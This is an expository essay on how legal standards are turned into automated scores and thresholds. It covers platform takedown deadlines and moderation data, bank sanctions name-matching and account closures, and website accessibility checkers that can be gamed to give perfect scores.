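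Courts can take months over such questions, but several legislatures have given online platforms only hours or days. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required large social networks to apply existing speech offences to posts that users complained about. It created no new offences. Fines could reach €50 million, according to Leuzinger. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced it in 2024. Two other laws also set deadlines.

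| Law | What starts the clock | Time to remove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetzDG (Germany, 2017–2024) | A complaint about a post | 24 hours if manifestly unlawful, usually 7 days otherwise | €50 million |
| Terrorist content regulation (EU, since 2022) | An order from a national authority | 1 hour | 4% of worldwide turnover, for persistent failure |
| Take It Down Act (US, platform duties since May 2026) | A valid request from the person depicted or their representative | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation |

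The one-hour deadline starts only after a public official has decided that the material is terrorist content. The official has to consider the true purpose of posting it, because the regulation exempts material posted for education, journalism, art or research. A platform that the authorities find to be exposed to terrorist content also has a separate duty to take its own measures against such content. The regulation doesn't require automated tools, and it requires human oversight where a platform uses them, but a large platform has few other ways to search its uploads.

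Under NetzDG, the platform had to judge each post. It could be fined for leaving unlawful posts up but not for removing lawful ones. *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?* (Alkiviadou, 2025) argues that tight deadlines, vague law and reliance on AI together lead platforms to remove lawful speech.

### From an offence to a score

A moderator who is unsure about a post could read the whole thread, ask the author what they meant or consult a lawyer. A short deadline makes all of that harder, and often the only choice left is to remove the post or keep it. Suppose that the platform puts the probability that a post is unlawful at p. Leaving an unlawful post up costs it L in expected penalties, and removing a lawful one costs it C in lost advertising and goodwill. Removal is the cheaper choice when

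p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L).

If L is the American penalty of $53,088 and C is an invented $5, the threshold is about 0.01%, so the platform would save money by removing a post that was 99.9% certain to be lawful. That exaggerates the pressure, because regulators will not catch and punish every failure. If one failure in a thousand led to a penalty, L would be about $53 and the threshold about 9%, which is still very low.

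At scale, the estimate of p comes from a classifier, a program trained on earlier moderation decisions to score each post. Intent, audience and news value affect the outcome only if they change the score, and the program may not have the information to assess them. People also overlook context. In January 2018, days after NetzDG's deadlines took full effect, Twitter blocked the account of *Titanic*, a German satirical magazine, for a post that imitated a far-right politician's language about Muslims to mock it.

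The formula predicts more removals than NetzDG complaints produced. YouTube removed about 27% of the items that people reported under the law in the first half of 2018, and Twitter removed about 11%, according to the companies' own reports. One reason may be that NetzDG's fines were for systematic failures, so a single wrong decision carried little risk.

Platforms also use fingerprints, much as copyright filters do, to find known extremist material. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a shared database of them. A member that identifies a terrorist video can add the video's fingerprint, and the others can then find copies on their own sites. Each company decides for itself what to do about a match.

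Meta's open-source tool PDQ turns a picture into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Two pictures match if their strings differ in no more than a set number of places, often 31. Software can check a video the same way, frame by frame.

Suppose an armed group films its fighters shooting prisoners and posts the video to attract recruits. A human rights organisation then posts an exact copy, with the date, the location and an appeal for witnesses. The frames are identical, so the fingerprints are too, and both uploads would still match if the platform tightened the threshold from 31 to 10, or even to zero. The evidence differs from the propaganda in its caption, account and intended audience, and the fingerprint contains none of these.

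Removing such a video can destroy evidence. When the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant in 2017 for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, it relied heavily on execution videos that had appeared on social media. If a filter blocks a video like that on upload, investigators may never learn that it exists.

### The Take It Down Act in its first months

Fingerprints suit intimate images better than extremist videos. If someone publishes a private sexual image without the consent of the person in it, a copy does much the same harm wherever it appears. Consent is hard to establish, because nobody can tell from the picture whether the person gave it.

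The Take It Down Act relies on a signed request from the person depicted or a representative. The request identifies the image, states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies. The law firm Orrick notes in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear.

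A platform has good reason to accept a removal request without investigating it. Perkins Coie, another law firm, points out that platforms have immunity if they remove everything reported but take on risk if they review requests closely. To defend a refusal, a platform might have to show the regulator the disputed post, which a federal privacy law may forbid. The Act also has no counter-notice procedure like the one in American copyright law. Tech Policy Press warns that such systems attract abusive requests against lawful and consensual material.

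Before the Act, at least one platform failed to remove nude images reported as non-consensual. Hindi (2026) describes an audit in which researchers, some at the University of Michigan, posted AI-generated nude images of fictional people on X and then reported them. According to Techopedia, they reported 25 images as copyright infringements and 25 under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 of the first group within 25 hours, and none of the second group in three weeks. The experiment covered only 50 images on one site, but the difference is hard to explain without the legal liability that backs a copyright notice.

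The duties on platforms took effect on 19 May 2026, and the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces them (FTC 2026). Indicator, a news site, checked 16 platforms and app stores in the week before the deadline and found a way to report such images on all of them except Apple's App Store. The FTC has since sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into sexual images, because the companies seemed to have no removal process.

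The courts have so far punished people who make and share the images. James Strahler received 15 years in prison in September for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Later that month the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for people whose removal requests have gone unanswered for 48 hours. The agency does not appear to have brought a case against a platform by then.

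There is little sign yet of the mass removal critics feared. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) reviewed seven platforms in June and found that most keep a reported image visible while they consider the request. That is bad for victims, but it suggests that platforms are not deleting everything as soon as it is reported. They may still approve nearly every request eventually. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Riana Pfefferkorn urged companies to publish how many requests they receive and reject. Without those figures, outsiders cannot estimate the number of wrongful removals.

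### The comments that disappeared

The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to measure how much removed speech is lawful. The think tank chose 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels run by media outlets and politicians, 20 each in France, Germany and Sweden. For two weeks per country in June and July 2023, its software collected the comments every eight to ten minutes and recorded which ones later disappeared.

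Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 (3.4%) disappeared. Legal experts from each country then assessed random samples of 1,000 deleted comments per platform in France and Germany, and all 1,624 deleted comments in Sweden.

| | Comments deleted | Share of the deleted comments that were lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
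| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |

Most of the deleted comments were ordinary opinions without insults or hate speech. The Future of Free Speech suggests that fear of NetzDG fines may explain why Germany had the highest share of lawful comments among those deleted.

The deletion rates give that explanation only mixed support. NetzDG covered both platforms, but the German Facebook pages had about half the deletion rate of the French ones, which the law did not cover. Germany had the highest rate only on YouTube. The pages also differed between countries, and the French sample included days of riots after police killed a teenager. The riots may have led to more unlawful comments.

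A larger problem is that the researchers could not tell whether a comment had been deleted by the platform, the page owner, or a commenter who had spotted a typing error. The lawyers did not assess the comments that stayed up, so the study can't show how much illegal speech the platforms missed. When a deleted comment was a reply, the lawyers could not see the comment it answered, so they too had to judge without the full context.

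Even if the platforms had made every deletion themselves, removing a lawful comment would not necessarily have been wrongful, because a platform may ban spam, nudity or insults that the criminal law permits. On the Swedish Facebook pages, 29.5% of the deleted comments were spam. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in 2021 that Facebook may prohibit lawful speech in its terms, provided that it tells users about a removal, gives reasons and lets them respond. So although the study is good evidence that most deleted comments were legal, it only weakly supports the claim that removal deadlines caused the deletions.

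### 3.8 billion decisions

Under the DSA, a platform that restricts a post, an account or a product listing must send the user a statement of reasons, specifying whether the ground was illegality or a breach of its terms. It must also submit the statement to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, where the public can see which grounds platforms give. In early September 2026, the database showed about 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

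Platforms based 99% of these decisions on their own terms rather than the law in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) cite an earlier estimate of over 99.8% in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*. They report that platforms probably rely on their terms because these are easier to invoke than laws that vary between member states.

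Material removed under a platform's terms can also be illegal, so this doesn't mean that 99% of the removed material was legal. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. LinkedIn and Pinterest say that they record a post under their terms even when it also breaks the law. Snapchat was the only platform that systematically marked the overlap, and it judged that 28.9% of its terms-based cases also involved illegal content. The database also covers much more than speech, and two of its three most common categories are prohibited products and breaches of consumer information rules.

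The 43% figure for automation is also unreliable, and probably too low. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their own periodic reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked almost all its decisions as manual but recorded nearly all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers call implausible.

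EU rules also require platforms to publish their software's accuracy, precision (the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of violating items that it caught), according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026). For user content, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall. If both figures describe the same set of posts, only about 1% of them broke the rules, and a filter that never flagged anything would have been almost exactly as accurate. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, after rounding, and 52% recall. Nearly all removals enforce the platforms' terms, so a removal presumably counts as correct in these figures if the terms support it. If so, even perfect scores would not show how often the software removes lawful speech.

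Users made 165 million appeals to the platforms themselves in two years, according to the Commission, and 30% succeeded. But when a platform removes a post under its terms, the result of an internal appeal usually depends on what those terms say, so the user may win or lose without anyone deciding whether the post was legal.

On this evidence, platforms have mostly bypassed the law on illegal speech without changing it. German courts still decide what counts as incitement, and classifier scores haven't changed the legal definition. Removal deadlines may still have affected what people can post, since a company that risks a fine has reason to write terms broad enough to cover anything that might be illegal. The published data don't show how much companies were motivated by fines and how much by the wish to keep advertisers happy.

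The Take It Down Act goes further because Congress itself required platforms to remove content by a deadline after a valid request, without a finding that the person depicted did not consent. The Act provides no procedure for restoring a lawful picture removed because of a false request, so the person who posted it depends on whatever appeal the platform chooses to offer.

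## Name matching and account closures in banking

Banks check their customers under two different kinds of law. Sanctions law is close to a pure rule, because it forbids a bank to deal with anyone on an official list. Laws against money laundering set a standard, under which a bank should match the strictness of its checks to the risk a customer presents. The hard part of applying sanctions law is finding out whether a customer is the person on the list. Money laundering laws require the bank to judge how risky the customer is, and it can avoid that judgment by closing the account.

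Most countries' laws on the subject follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that grew out of a 1989 summit on drug money. Its "know your customer" duties, as de Koker and Casanovas (2024), in *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services*, describe them, require a bank to:

- establish who the customer is and verify it from reliable, independent documents or data;
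- find out who actually owns or controls a customer that is a company (the "beneficial owner");
- build a profile of the customer's expected business and rate the risk, which includes checking the name against sanctions lists;
- monitor transactions, investigate those that do not fit the profile, and report suspicious ones to the national authorities.

FATF's older standards mostly had governments spell out which checks banks must make. Since 2012, FATF has required a risk-based approach. Banks must look harder at higher-risk customers, and governments may let them make simpler checks on the rest. The law usually leaves each bank to decide which checks are adequate. UN sanctions are an exception, and a bank must comply with them even when a customer looks harmless.

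Transaction monitoring software defines "unusual" numerically. If a customer who normally receives £2,000 a month receives £40,000, the software may raise an alert. The money could come from fraud or from the sale of a boat, and the bank may never learn which. A sanctions alert, by contrast, has a right answer, because the customer either is the listed person or isn't.

### From list to analyst

Screening software compares each customer's name with the names on sanctions lists when the customer applies, and again when a list changes. The main American list comes from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and an international bank will also load UN, EU and British lists.

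Looking only for identical names would miss too many people, since names have variant spellings and many listed people write theirs in another alphabet. Screening tools therefore use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are. A simple method counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other:

similarity = 1 − (changes needed ÷ length of the longer name)

Suppose the list contains the invented name Viktor Melnik. If his passport spells it Victor Melnyk, two of the 13 characters differ (counting the space), and the score is 1 − 2/13, or about 85%. A different man, Viktor Melnikov, has two extra letters in a name of 15 characters, so he scores 1 − 2/15, or about 87%. Any threshold low enough to catch Melnyk will therefore also flag Melnikov. Commercial tools use better formulas, which can allow for pronunciation, word order and nicknames, but a name alone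 often doesn't contain enough information to tell two people apart.

Sanctions law does not specify a threshold, so the bank or its vendor chooses one. In their guidance on validating models, bank regulators expect somebody to test choices like this. When a score passes the threshold, the software raises an alert. An analyst then compares the customer's date of birth, nationality and address with whatever details the list gives for the sanctioned person. If the details clearly differ, the analyst closes the alert. If they agree, the bank must freeze the assets or refuse the business, depending on the sanctions, and tell the authorities.

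### Ten people in a million

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, ten of whom are on a sanctions list. Its name-matching tool catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false alerts

10 ÷ (5,000 + 10) ≈ 0.2%

The tool gives the correct answer for 99.5% of customers, but 99.8% of its roughly 5,010 alerts are wrong. This happens because the base rate, the share of customers who are listed, is so low that even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

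Reducing the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would still leave about 500 false alerts, and only 2% of all alerts would be right. For half the alerts to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only one customer in 100,000. Name matching can't easily achieve that rate, but checking a second piece of information can help a lot. If comparing years of birth eliminated 98% of the original false alerts, about 100 would remain beside the ten true ones, and 9% of alerts would be right. However, the tool would then miss a listed person whose year of birth was wrong in either record.

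A tool whose alerts are right 0.2% of the time can still be useful. This one has narrowed a million customers down to 5,010, including all ten listed people. At ten minutes an alert, one analyst would need about half a year to check them all. But the work is repetitive, and an analyst who cleared every alert unread would be right 99.8% of the time while letting all ten listed people through. If somebody treats an unchecked alert as a match, the customer harmed is almost certainly not on the list.

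### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer refused because his name was on the government's "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). He and his wife bought a car that day in her name only, the Federalist Society notes.

The warning came from TransUnion, a credit reporting agency. Since 2002 it had sold an add-on to its credit reports called OFAC Name Screen Alert. According to the Supreme Court's summary, reproduced by the law firm Severson, TransUnion used third-party software to compare the consumer's name with OFAC's list and marked the credit report with a "potential match" if the first and last names matched. It compared nothing else, ignoring birth dates, social security numbers and even middle initials (Nixon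 Peabody, 2021).

TransUnion's product therefore left out the steps that make name matching tolerable. No analyst reviewed the alert before it reached the car dealer who bought the report. Because doing business with a listed person is illegal, the dealer had a strong reason to refuse the sale, and it had little means of investigating the match. TransUnion eventually took the alert off any future reports about Ramirez, but this corrected the error only for him.

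Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained such alerts. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit reporting agencies to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The word "reasonable" makes this a legal standard, but there was little dispute that TransUnion had breached it, according to the Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action*. The jury awarded each person nearly $1,000 for the violations and over $6,000 in punitive damages, about $60 million in all. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict but cut the damages to $40 million.

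In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that most of the 8,185 people could not sue for damages. The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only genuine disputes, so a plaintiff needs "standing", which requires having suffered a concrete harm. Violating a legal right created by Congress is not enough by itself. The Court asked whether each person's injury resembled a harm that American courts had traditionally recognised.

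The Supreme Court found that 1,853 people, including Ramirez, had suffered concrete harm because TransUnion had sent their reports to third parties during the seven months the case covered. It reasoned that telling a business that a customer may be a terrorist is much like defamation. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was misleading but not literally false, and the Court did not think the difference mattered.

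The alerts about the other 6,332 stayed in TransUnion's internal files during those months. The majority held that inaccurate information has not traditionally been grounds for a lawsuit if nobody passes it on. These plaintiffs argued that TransUnion might have sent out their reports at any time. The Court said that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm can justify an order to prevent it, but a risk that never materialised does not justify damages.

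Ramirez and the others also brought two claims about the format of the letters TransUnion sent to the people it had flagged, but only Ramirez could sue on these. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, stressed that none of the others had shown that they even opened the letters, SCOTUSblog reports. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented along with the Court's three liberals, objecting that Congress had already decided that such conduct deserved a remedy.

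The Court did not accept that matching names was adequate checking. It left the duty of accuracy unchanged but reduced the number of people in the case who could claim damages for a breach by 77%. This creates a perverse incentive, because wrong alerts expose a company to the least liability while they are still in its own files, which is also when they are easiest to correct. The duty is also narrow. It covers only agencies that compile reports about consumers for others to use, so it does not apply to a bank that screens its own customers.

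### When the bank closes the account

An analyst can usually resolve a sanctions alert by checking a date of birth, but no document settles whether a customer is too risky. A bank with doubts can therefore ask for more information, watch the account more closely, or close it. FATF's standards require a bank to end the relationship if it can't manage the risk.

In 2014 so many banks were closing the accounts of remittance companies, which send migrants' earnings home, that regulators around the world became alarmed. De Koker and Casanovas describe Dahabshiil, which carried money from Somalis in Britain to their families in Somalia. Barclays, the last large British bank to serve it, endangered those payments when it decided to close the account. That October FATF warned against "the wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer" without seriously considering each customer's risk. The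 banks FATF was criticising had treated a customer's line of business, which is evidence of risk, as the whole assessment.

De Koker and Casanovas call it over-compliance when a bank goes well beyond what the law requires. They draw on a 2011 study of South African banks, which could make simpler identity checks for a basic account aimed at people on low incomes. Many did not do so, and interviews with compliance officers identified 14 reasons. Some officers were unsure what the regulations meant, so they designed procedures to satisfy every interpretation a court might adopt. Others feared penalties, including damage to their own careers, or thought the regulator would not forgive mistakes.

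Software was partly to blame, because introducing simpler checks meant changing enrolment forms and the information systems behind them, which was expensive and could take years. Some banks also found it easier to manage one strict procedure for the whole group. Where the law gave banks discretion, senior managers usually replaced it with fixed rules, because they thought compliance would be too difficult to ensure if the staff who met customers used their own judgement. Those rules tended to be more rigid than the law was meant to be. Bamberger described much the same shift from principle to rule in risk-management software.

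The study relied on the officers' own explanations, and South Africa's rules at the time were more prescriptive than today's risk-based ones. De Koker and Casanovas argue that the same pressures still apply and that the risk-based approach may add to them. FATF has advised countries to start by presuming that terrorist financing has severe consequences. Some assessments then treat a suspicious $100 transaction as seriously as one of $100,000, which makes small customers and institutions look riskier than they are.

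A bank can close an account because of cost even when it trusts the customer. If an account earns the bank £150 a year and the extra checks cost £400 (invented figures), closing it is the profitable choice. De Koker and Casanovas note that banks often cite such costs but rarely disclose any calculation for a particular customer. Closures can also defeat the law's purpose, because people without bank accounts turn to cash and less regulated services, where money is harder for investigators to trace.

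### Aunts, cousins and sports officials

Banks must take extra care with "politically exposed persons", such as senior politicians, because their positions put them at greater risk of bribery. Banks must do the same for their families and close associates. In 2023, after British parliamentarians complained that banks had questioned them excessively or refused them accounts, Parliament ordered the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, to investigate.

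The FCA's *The treatment of Politically Exposed Persons* (2024) examined the policies of 15 firms, which together held about 60% of the market for main current accounts. British guidance reserves the label "politically exposed person" for people in truly prominent public positions, and a firm may go further only for reasons connected with risk. Seven of the 15 firms used wider definitions than the FCA expected. One included board members of government-funded charities and officials of political pressure groups, and others included officials of international sports organisations. One firm extended "family" to aunts, uncles, nieces and nephews without explaining why, and another routinely included cousins and grandparents. Five firms lacked suitable procedures for reconsidering the label after someone left office.

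The label is a proxy for the risk of corruption and automatically triggers extra checks, including questions about where the customer's money came from. If a bank's definition includes nieces, a student whose aunt is a minister may have to explain the source of her savings. The FCA also pointed out that time spent on such customers takes the bank's attention away from riskier ones.

The evidence on account closures is weaker. All 15 firms said they would not turn away a British politically exposed person just for being one. In the customer files it read, the FCA found nobody turned away for that reason and only a few excessive requests for information. But it read just 40 files, from five firms, and ten of the files concerned foreign officials.

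The firms attributed their refusals and closures to financial crime concerns, a category that included customers who had not supplied information when asked. So a bank could wrongly label someone a politically exposed person, send an unnecessary questionnaire, get no reply, and close the account without recording political exposure as the reason. The FCA's figures do not show how often that happened. The review also found that a few firms were accepting no politically exposed persons because they were in regulatory programmes to repair their controls.

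Parliament has changed the law for this group. Since January 2024 firms have had to start by assuming that British politically exposed persons present less risk than foreign ones, and to check them less extensively unless they find other signs of risk. The FCA told all firms to correct their policies and proposed clearer guidance. It says individuals can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Few groups of bank customers can count on this much attention, and this one included members of the legislature. Somali families who lose their remittances when a bank closes an account are not even customers of that bank.

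### A fraction of the list

Some banks screen customers too little. Starling, a British online bank, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. According to the FCA, Starling discovered in January 2023 that its automated screening had been comparing customers with only a fraction of the full sanctions list since 2017.

If a bank never loaded a name, neither a better matching formula nor a more careful analyst can find it. The omission is also hard to notice from the tool's output, because an incomplete list produces fewer false alerts and could make the system look well tuned. One way to detect it is to test the system with names that should match.

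After the FCA raised serious concerns about Starling's controls in 2021, the bank agreed not to open new accounts for high-risk customers until those controls improved. It then opened more than 54,000 such accounts. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a penalty of £28,959,426, which would have been £40,959,426 if Starling had not agreed to settle. The penalty covered both this failing and the incomplete list, so it doesn't show how much Starling would have been fined for the list alone.

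### What each mistake costs the bank

American penalties have been much larger. HSBC agreed to pay $1.92 billion in 2012 over Mexican drug money, and BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $8.9 billion in 2014 for doing business with countries and entities under US sanctions. More recently, Meizlish (2026) reported a $1.2 billion fine against Bank of America in *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine for Illicit Finance*.

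These penalties were for serious failures, not for one overlooked name. But a compliance officer can't tell in advance which overlooked customer will lead investigators to such failures. American sanctions law also allows a civil penalty for a single prohibited transaction, even if the bank did not know the customer was on the list.

Wrongly closing an account seldom costs a bank more than the customer's business. De Koker and Casanovas found no firm legal rule against ending relationships unnecessarily, and they observe that supervisors have generally not examined why a bank refused a particular client or how good its data were. FATF and national regulators have asked banks to show restraint, but the banks paid more attention to the fines. The $60 million verdict against TransUnion, which is not a bank, is a rare case of false positives becoming expensive.

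Secrecy makes a wrong closure harder to challenge. American banks must not reveal that they have reported a customer's activity as suspicious, so a cautious bank may explain nothing. In September 2026 five US agencies clarified that the law does not require total silence, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Their statement allows, but does not require, a bank to tell a customer that a closure might relate to suspected fraud and to discuss the underlying transactions, as long as it does not disclose the report.

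### The plan to end "check-the-box" programmes

In April 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that administers the main anti-money-laundering law, proposed to change what it expects of banks' compliance programmes. According to FinCEN's summary, the proposal would move the programmes away from a purely "check-the-box" exercise and judge them by their effectiveness. Banks would have more freedom to shift resources from low-risk to high-risk customers. Once a bank had properly established a programme, its regulators could bring certain actions over how it ran the programme only for the most serious deficiencies, and they would have to consult FinCEN before taking some of them.

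The public could comment until 9 June. Three other financial regulators made parallel proposals in April. The Federal Reserve followed in July with a proposal to concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. As of late October, Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposals.

The proposal addresses one cause of over-compliance, the fear that a regulator will punish a minor mistake. A bank that expected some tolerance might keep more remittance companies as customers. But FinCEN's summary mentions no penalty for closing accounts without good reason, and the South African banks did not use all the freedom they already had. The proposal also does not change sanctions law, so banks would still be under pressure to flag every similar name.

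If examiners accept well-written policies and an expensive monitoring tool as proof that a programme is "properly established", banks could get protection for having the kind of structure that Edelman called symbolic. This risk depends largely on whether examiners test what the programme catches.

On 1 December 2026 FATF published an evaluation of the United States, based on a visit in March, before FinCEN made its proposal. The findings were mixed, although the trade publication Compliance Week covered them under the headline *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026). *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the country achieved high or substantial effectiveness on nine of eleven outcomes, with the supervision of banks and the use of sanctions among its strengths. FATF gave its lowest rating to the other two, the transparency of company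 ownership and the supervision of non-financial businesses such as lawyers, accountants and estate agents.

Even a good screening tool is limited by missing information about who owns companies. Congress's ownership-reporting scheme was originally going to cover about 32 million companies. The Treasury has since exempted American companies, leaving an estimated 11,667 foreign ones a year, and it made the exemption permanent in August 2026. State registries generally do not collect the names of beneficial owners. When a company opens an account, the bank can ask who owns it but has little official information to check the answer against. If a sanctioned owner gives someone else's name, the tool will compare the wrong name with the sanctions list and find no match.

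## Website accessibility checkers and overlays

A bank's software can check names against a sanctions list, but disability law gives website owners no such list. In the United States, Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires state and local governments to give disabled people an equal opportunity to use their services, and to communicate with them as effectively as with everyone else. Title III places similar duties on businesses open to the public. To apply these duties to an online tax form, someone has to judge whether a blind taxpayer can complete it about as quickly, privately and independently as a sighted one.

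Web developers need more specific instructions, which they usually take from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). W3C, the organisation that develops the web's technical standards, publishes these guidelines at three levels of strictness: A, AA and AAA. Level AA of version 2.1, which dates from 2018, is a common target in regulations and legal settlements. It has 50 criteria, including a minimum contrast between text and background and a requirement that people can operate the page from a keyboard.

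### From equal access to a score

WCAG is itself a proxy for equal access, though a careful one. Its criteria describe web pages, and a page can meet all of them and still be unusable for some of the people who need it. W3C acknowledges that the guidelines can't meet the needs of people with every type and combination of disability. Levels below AAA also omit some requirements. Only Level AAA requires a way to look up what an abbreviation means, so a benefits form full of unexplained abbreviations could meet Level AA and still confuse an applicant with a cognitive disability.

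Checking software covers only part of WCAG. A program can calculate a contrast ratio exactly from two colour values, but deciding whether a heading describes the text below it is much harder to automate. Accessible Web's *ADA Title II Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that sells testing software, counts about 67 automated tests and 88 manual ones for the 50 criteria. One criterion can need both kinds, so a tool may list it as covered after testing only the part that can be automated.

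As a last step, Lighthouse, Google's free checker, reduces each page's results to an accessibility score out of 100. It marks each check as passed or failed for the whole page and takes a weighted average. A missing label on a newsletter sign-up box therefore lowers the score as much as a missing label on the only field of a tax form.

Suppose a city posts a map of roads closed by flooding. Blind people use screen readers, programs that read web pages aloud. For a picture, the screen reader reads a text description from the page's code. The city's publishing system has automatically filled in the map's description as "image123".

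| Step | Question about the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disability law | Can a blind resident find out which roads are closed? | No |
| WCAG | Does the description serve the same purpose as the map? | No |
| Checker | Does the picture have a description? | Yes |
| Score | What weighted share of the checks did the page pass? | 100 |

Some developers have added a check for descriptions that look like file names. If the city then changes the description to "map", the page will pass again, but the blind resident still won't know which roads are closed.

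Checkers can also report faults that hardly matter. WCAG 2.1 has a "parsing" criterion, which requires tidy code that browsers and screen readers can interpret. *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021*, a British government report, lists parsing among the main problems found. W3C has since dropped the criterion from WCAG 2.2, because browsers and screen readers now cope with untidy code. The company behind axe, the testing engine that Lighthouse uses, then removed two related checks, so a site that had failed them could get a better result without changing anything. According to HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how websites are built, those checks had affected millions of the sites in its 2022 survey.

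### A perfect score for an unusable page

In 2019 the web developer Manuel Matuzović set out to make a page that nobody could use and that Lighthouse would still rate as perfect. *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score* describes how he did it. He started with a simple, accessible page containing a heading, some text, a link and a short form, and then shut out one group of visitors after another:

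- He hid the whole page from screen readers with a single attribute in the code.
- He removed the outline that shows keyboard users where they are on the page, and then disabled every key.
- For people with poor sight who use Windows's high-contrast mode, he gave the text the same colour as the background.
- He made the mouse pointer invisible and stopped the page from responding to clicks.
- He faded the text until it was almost invisible, and shrank it to one pixel so that Safari's simplified reading view would not work either.

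He even encoded the text so that people could not easily read it in the page's source code. The score was still 100.

By October 2021, Lighthouse had begun to detect two of these tricks, the attribute that hid the page from screen readers and the faded text. Matuzović evaded both checks with small changes to the code. Goodhart's law predicts this kind of contest whenever somebody wants the score more than the result, and HTTP Archive explicitly applies the law to accessibility scores.

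A real website owner has no reason to sabotage a page, so the demonstration can't show how often high scores mislead people. But at least one of the tricks matches a common fault. Matuzović deleted the focus outline without losing a point, and the British officials also listed the lack of a visible focus among the main problems on public sector websites.

### How much checkers find

The UK's Government Digital Service, which sets standards for official websites, ran the best-known independent test in 2017. Its staff describe in *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017) how they built a site full of deliberate failures. They put in 142 barriers and ran 13 automated tools on them. The best tool found 40% of the barriers and the worst found 13%, according to the published results, *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*

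Jared Smith of WebAIM, a non-profit that makes the checker WAVE, objected that this method rewards whichever tool flags the most "errors", including ones that make no difference to users. He also found at least eight items that WAVE flags but the testers had missed or recorded wrongly. Smith was defending his own product, but his first objection is sound, because the test measured false negatives and a tool that flagged everything would have come top.

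The figures are also nearly ten years old, and the tools have changed. More recent work has compared checkers on real sites, where nobody knows how many barriers there are. *Scan Report* (2026) ran four checkers on pages of GOV.UK, the British government's website, and counted the problems that only one of them reported. This kind of comparison shows how much the tools disagree, but it can't detect barriers that all four missed.

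Estimates of what checkers catch vary widely, partly because some people count criteria and others count individual faults. Suppose a tool can test 15 of the 50 criteria, or 30%. It scans a site with 100 faults and finds 80, all of them faint text or missing picture descriptions. The tool has found 80% of the faults although it covers only 30% of the criteria. If the owner repairs those 80 and scans again, the tool will find none of the 20 that remain.

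Real websites show this lopsided pattern. Six types of error account for 96% of those detected in WebAIM's yearly survey, according to the designer Matthias Ott, and they have been the same six since the survey began in 2019. Vendors' estimates of the share of issues that tools catch need particular care, because companies selling software benefit from a high figure and those selling human audits benefit from a low one. The accessibility firm AFixt puts the share at about 30% in *Why Your Lighthouse Score of 100 Means Almost Nothing*.

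WebAIM uses WAVE to survey the home pages of the top million websites. In 2026 it found an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 the year before, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026). Ott's table shows that 95.9% of the pages had at least one detectable failure, the first increase since 2020. The average isn't adjusted for page length, so part of the rise may reflect longer pages rather than less careful coding. The other 4.1% may still be inaccessible, since Matuzović's page would have scored well on a similar measure.

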